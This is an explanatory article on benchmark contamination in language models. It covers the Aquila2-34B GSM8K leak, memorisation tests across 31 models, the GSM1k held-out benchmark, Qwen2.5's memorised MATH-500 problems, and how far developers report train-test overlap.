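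Zhou and colleagues also found that LLaMA-2-7B's score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 26.8 to 8.5 after they trained it on the benchmarks' training sets alone. But they trained their models only on benchmark data, and they warn that a leak during pre-training might have different effects. The GSM8K test set was a tiny part of Aquila2-34B's training data, so it is unlikely to have damaged the model's other abilities.

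They advised developers to search the pre-training data for runs of about 13 tokens that also occur in a benchmark, and to publish the overlap next to the scores. They also suggested describing the data in more detail and, where possible, leaving out the training splits of well-known benchmarks. Leaving out those splits would have gone well beyond normal practice, since BAAI and others were deliberately adding academic datasets.

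### Testing 31 open models

In *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024), Xu, Wang and colleagues checked 31 models for traces of GSM8K and of MATH, a harder benchmark of competition problems. The team was at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory.

Their method tests whether a model has memorized the wording of a problem. They had ChatGPT reword each problem and solution three times, keeping the numbers and the reasoning. They then checked whether the model could predict the next five tokens exactly from five random points in each text. A model that has trained on the original problems should do better on the originals than on the reworded versions.

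Aquila2-34B correctly continued 22.2% of the passages from GSM8K's test split but only 15.3% of the reworded versions, a relative drop of 31%. Xu and colleagues calculated this relative drop for both the training and test splits, then subtracted the test figure from the training figure. A large difference suggests that the model trained more on the training split than on the test split.

| Model | Drop on training split (%) | Drop on test split (%) | Difference |
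|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 44.1 | 8.5 | 35.5 |
| Qwen-14B | 50.5 | 15.3 | 35.2 |
| InternLM2-7B | 49.0 | 18.9 | 30.1 |
| InternLM2-20B | 50.2 | 21.1 | 29.1 |
| Aquila2-7B | 55.1 | 31.9 | 23.2 |
| Aquila2-34B | 54.3 | 31.2 | 23.1 |
| Qwen-1.8B | 52.6 | 29.7 | 22.9 |
| Phi-2 | 14.1 | 3.5 | 10.6 |
| Orca-2-7B | 29.8 | 23.3 | 6.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 6.0 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.2 | 5.3 | 1.0 |

The last column is a poor guide to test leaks because, as Xu and colleagues point out, a value near zero can mean that a model saw neither split or both. The drop on the test split is more useful here, and the two Aquila2 models have the largest drops of the 31 models.

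The two Aquila2 models also had the largest increases in perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is to predict, when the test solutions were reworded. Perplexity rose by 48% for Aquila2-34B and by 66% for Aquila2-7B. The next largest increase was 38%, for BAAI's older Aquila-7B.

BAAI confirmed the leak only for the 34B models, but these results suggest that the 7B model was also trained on the test problems. They don't prove it, because training on one part of GSM8K also makes a model more sensitive to rewording in the rest. Xu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B 20 times on the same 1,000 GSM8K problems. Before the training, rewording problems outside that set raised the model's perplexity by less than 1%. Afterwards, it raised it by 19%. The Aquila2 figures are far above 19%, but no fixed threshold separates a leak from heavy training on similar problems.

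The team downloaded Aquila2-34B on 14 November 2023, about three weeks after BAAI replaced the weights and two days before BAAI's note, so the traces were still in version 1.2.

### What a known leak looked like from outside

Aquila2-34B was also a useful check on the method, since BAAI had already confirmed the leak. Xu and colleagues treated a problem as suspicious if the model continued it correctly from all five points. None of the 1,319 test problems met this criterion for Aquila2-34B. The model continued a problem correctly from at most three points, which it did for 42 problems.

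They attribute the failure to the answer format. GSM8K's solutions put a row of hash signs before the final number, but Aquila2-34B consistently wrote "The answer is" instead. This would also explain its 0.61% score on Hugging Face's leaderboard. BAAI had described the problems in dataset A as untreated, so either it changed their format later or the model had learned the phrase from other exercises.

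The layout can't explain every miss, though. Many of the starting points fell within the questions, where the closing phrase makes no difference, so a model that had memorized the questions would have correctly continued far more than 22% of the passages. Aquila2-34B seems to have become familiar with the test problems without being able to reproduce them word for word.

For this reason, a search for exact wording can miss even a complete leak. Xu and colleagues conclude that about half of the 31 models may have trained on benchmark training data, and that some may have seen test data. For example, Qwen-1.8B passed the five-point check on 223 GSM8K training problems and 25 MATH test problems. But they write that their metric "does not imply cheating", and they don't treat a low result as proof that a model is uncontaminated.

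This caution matters because very different practices can lie behind such figures. Training on a benchmark's training split is allowed, unlike training on its test split, and OpenAI openly did this with GSM8K and MATH for GPT-4. The results for Qwen-7B fit this practice well, as the model could reproduce the wording of the training problems but hardly that of the test problems. Like Kunlun's test, this method can't detect training on other school exercises.

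### Was the problem particularly Chinese?

The eleven models with the largest difference between the two splits were all Chinese. This is partly because 21 of the 31 models were Chinese, but the result would still be unlikely if developers everywhere had behaved alike. It suggests that Chinese developers of open models were more likely to train heavily on the training split. It is much weaker evidence about test leaks, and some Chinese models, such as DeepSeekMath-7B and Baichuan2-7B, showed almost no sign of either problem.

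A more direct way to find inflated scores is to write a new test. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this at the American company Scale AI for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from language models, and called the set GSM1k. They kept it private so that developers could not train on it.

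The comparison only works if the two tests are equally hard. People given 15 minutes solved on average 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. When shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, people identified the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Differences between the tests are therefore unlikely to explain a large fall in a model's score.

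| Model | Developer | GSM8K | GSM1k | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 01.AI (China) | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 |
| Command | Cohere (Canada) | 44.7 | 38.3 | 6.5 |
| Phi-2 | Microsoft (US) | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Meta (US) | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Mistral (France) | 59.1 | 55.7 | 3.5 |
| Yi-34B-Chat | 01.AI (China) | 68.5 | 65.0 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI (US) | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 |
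| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic (US) | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 |

A Chinese model's score dropped the most between GSM8K and the new problems in GSM1k, but the families whose scores dropped most consistently were Microsoft's Phi and France's Mistral. Inflated GSM8K scores were therefore not only a Chinese problem. The GSM1k results can't show whether they were more common in China, because Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI tested few Chinese models and none from the Aquila or Qwen families.

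Individual results also depend on the prompt. With the standard prompt, DeepSeekMath-7B-RL scored 3.1 points higher on GSM1k than on GSM8K, but with another prompt it scored 6.4 points lower. Its GSM8K score was only 18.7% with the standard prompt, against 76.0% with the other, so the 3.1-point difference probably reflects answer formats more than mathematical ability.

Leaked test problems may not explain the falls either. Models that assigned higher probability to GSM8K's test problems tended to have larger score drops on GSM1k, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their public training data, yet their scores showed almost no inflation. Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI suggest that developers may also inflate scores by collecting data that resembles a benchmark, or by keeping whichever version of a model scores best on it. BAAI had used benchmark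 scores to adjust Aquila2-34B's training data, so the model's scores could have been somewhat inflated even without the leak.

Even the models whose scores fell most on GSM1k solved many of its problems, which they could not have seen before. Phi-2, for example, got about half of them right. Aquila2-34B may also have been reasonably good at school mathematics, and a test on new problems like these would have shown how good it was.

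### From GSM8K to harder tests

GSM8K is no longer a useful way to compare leading models. The best reported scores had passed 95% by June 2024, leaving almost no room for one model to beat another. Scale AI promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025 because it expected school mathematics to be too easy by then. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does not include GSM8K in its list of standard tests of mathematical reasoning.

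Contamination has since spread to the tests that replaced GSM8K. Wu and colleagues, most of them at Fudan University and some at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, studied Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models because of a strange result in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. Other researchers had found that Qwen2.5 improved on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, even when they assigned rewards at random. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, and they did little or nothing for Meta's Llama models.

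There were two plausible explanations. Qwen2.5 might have been so good at mathematics that almost any further training brought out its ability, or it might have been trained on the problems and memorized the answers. To find out which, the team gave the models the first 60% of each problem and checked whether they could supply the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Llama3.1-8B (%) |
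|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only the first 60% of each question. The missing part usually contains information needed to solve the problem, so skill can't explain this result. The model could not complete any problems from the two newest tests, which were released after the model. These results are much stronger evidence of memorised test problems than anything outsiders found in Aquila2-34B.

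There had been earlier signs of contamination. In tests by Xu and colleagues, rewording the MATH test solutions raised perplexity by 70% for the first-generation Qwen-14B, compared with 41% for Aquila2-34B.

Wu and colleagues then repeated the reinforcement learning on randomly generated arithmetic, which no model could have memorised. Correct rewards produced steady gains, random rewards did not, and rewarding wrong answers made the model worse. They concluded that the gains on MATH-500 came from memory. The truncation test supports this well, but the arithmetic experiment is less decisive because novelty is not the only difference between long sums and competition problems. Part of the apparent gain on MATH-500 also came from the model adapting to the chat prompt's layout.

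They suspect that the problems came from web pages, including GitHub repositories that store benchmarks with their solutions. If so, the source was different from BAAI's case, where a partner recommended a curated dataset. The GSM8K leak spoiled one score of one model, but Qwen2.5 had become the usual model for reinforcement learning research, so its contamination misled other researchers about which training methods work.

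### Does it pay to admit a leak?

CONDA, a research workshop on data contamination, lists Aquila2-34B in its public register of contamination. The workshop's organisers accepted bpHigh's entry with no evidence beyond BAAI's model cards. Xu and colleagues described the whole Aquila2 series as trained on GSM8K data, a broader claim than BAAI had made.

Most developers disclosed much less. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, examined the main models of 30 developers, using information available by 1 September 2024. Only nine had published enough for readers to judge how much of the test data was in the training data. Four of these had released their training data, and five had published overlap figures along with their method. Of the Chinese developers, Alibaba was among the nine, while DeepSeek and 01.AI were not. The survey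 did not include BAAI.

BAAI's note would probably not have met the survey's standard. Developers who kept their data private had to give an overlap figure for each benchmark they reported and describe how they had calculated it, and BAAI did neither. Meeting the standard does not guarantee clean scores, however. Alibaba met it with Qwen2, but the next generation, Qwen2.5, could complete MATH-500 problems from memory. One weakness is that developers choose their own rules for what counts as a match.

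In the short run, admitting a leak probably hurts a developer more than staying silent. BAAI lost a score it could have used against competitors, and its leak was recorded in a register, while a developer that never searches its data has nothing to report. The signs of MATH contamination in Qwen, published in 2024, did not stop researchers from adopting Qwen2.5, although it was also a strong model.

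Staying silent about contamination can also harm a developer once outsiders have evidence. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's results on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, were free of contamination. Others then found that it solved ten out of ten older problems and none of the newer ones. Zhang and colleagues at Stanford argue that such episodes damage trust in all published scores, including those of careful developers. BAAI was already in a similar position because Kunlun's table had singled out Aquila2-34B. Silence would no longer have kept its reputation clean, and a clear explanation was probably better than lasting suspicion.

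Admitting overlap would hurt a developer less if every developer had to report it, since readers would see the same kind of figures for all models. The Stanford team tried to organise a common procedure for reporting overlap. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but most developers had too little incentive to take part. Asking developers individually worked somewhat better, and three of the nine that met the standard provided their information after the team contacted them.
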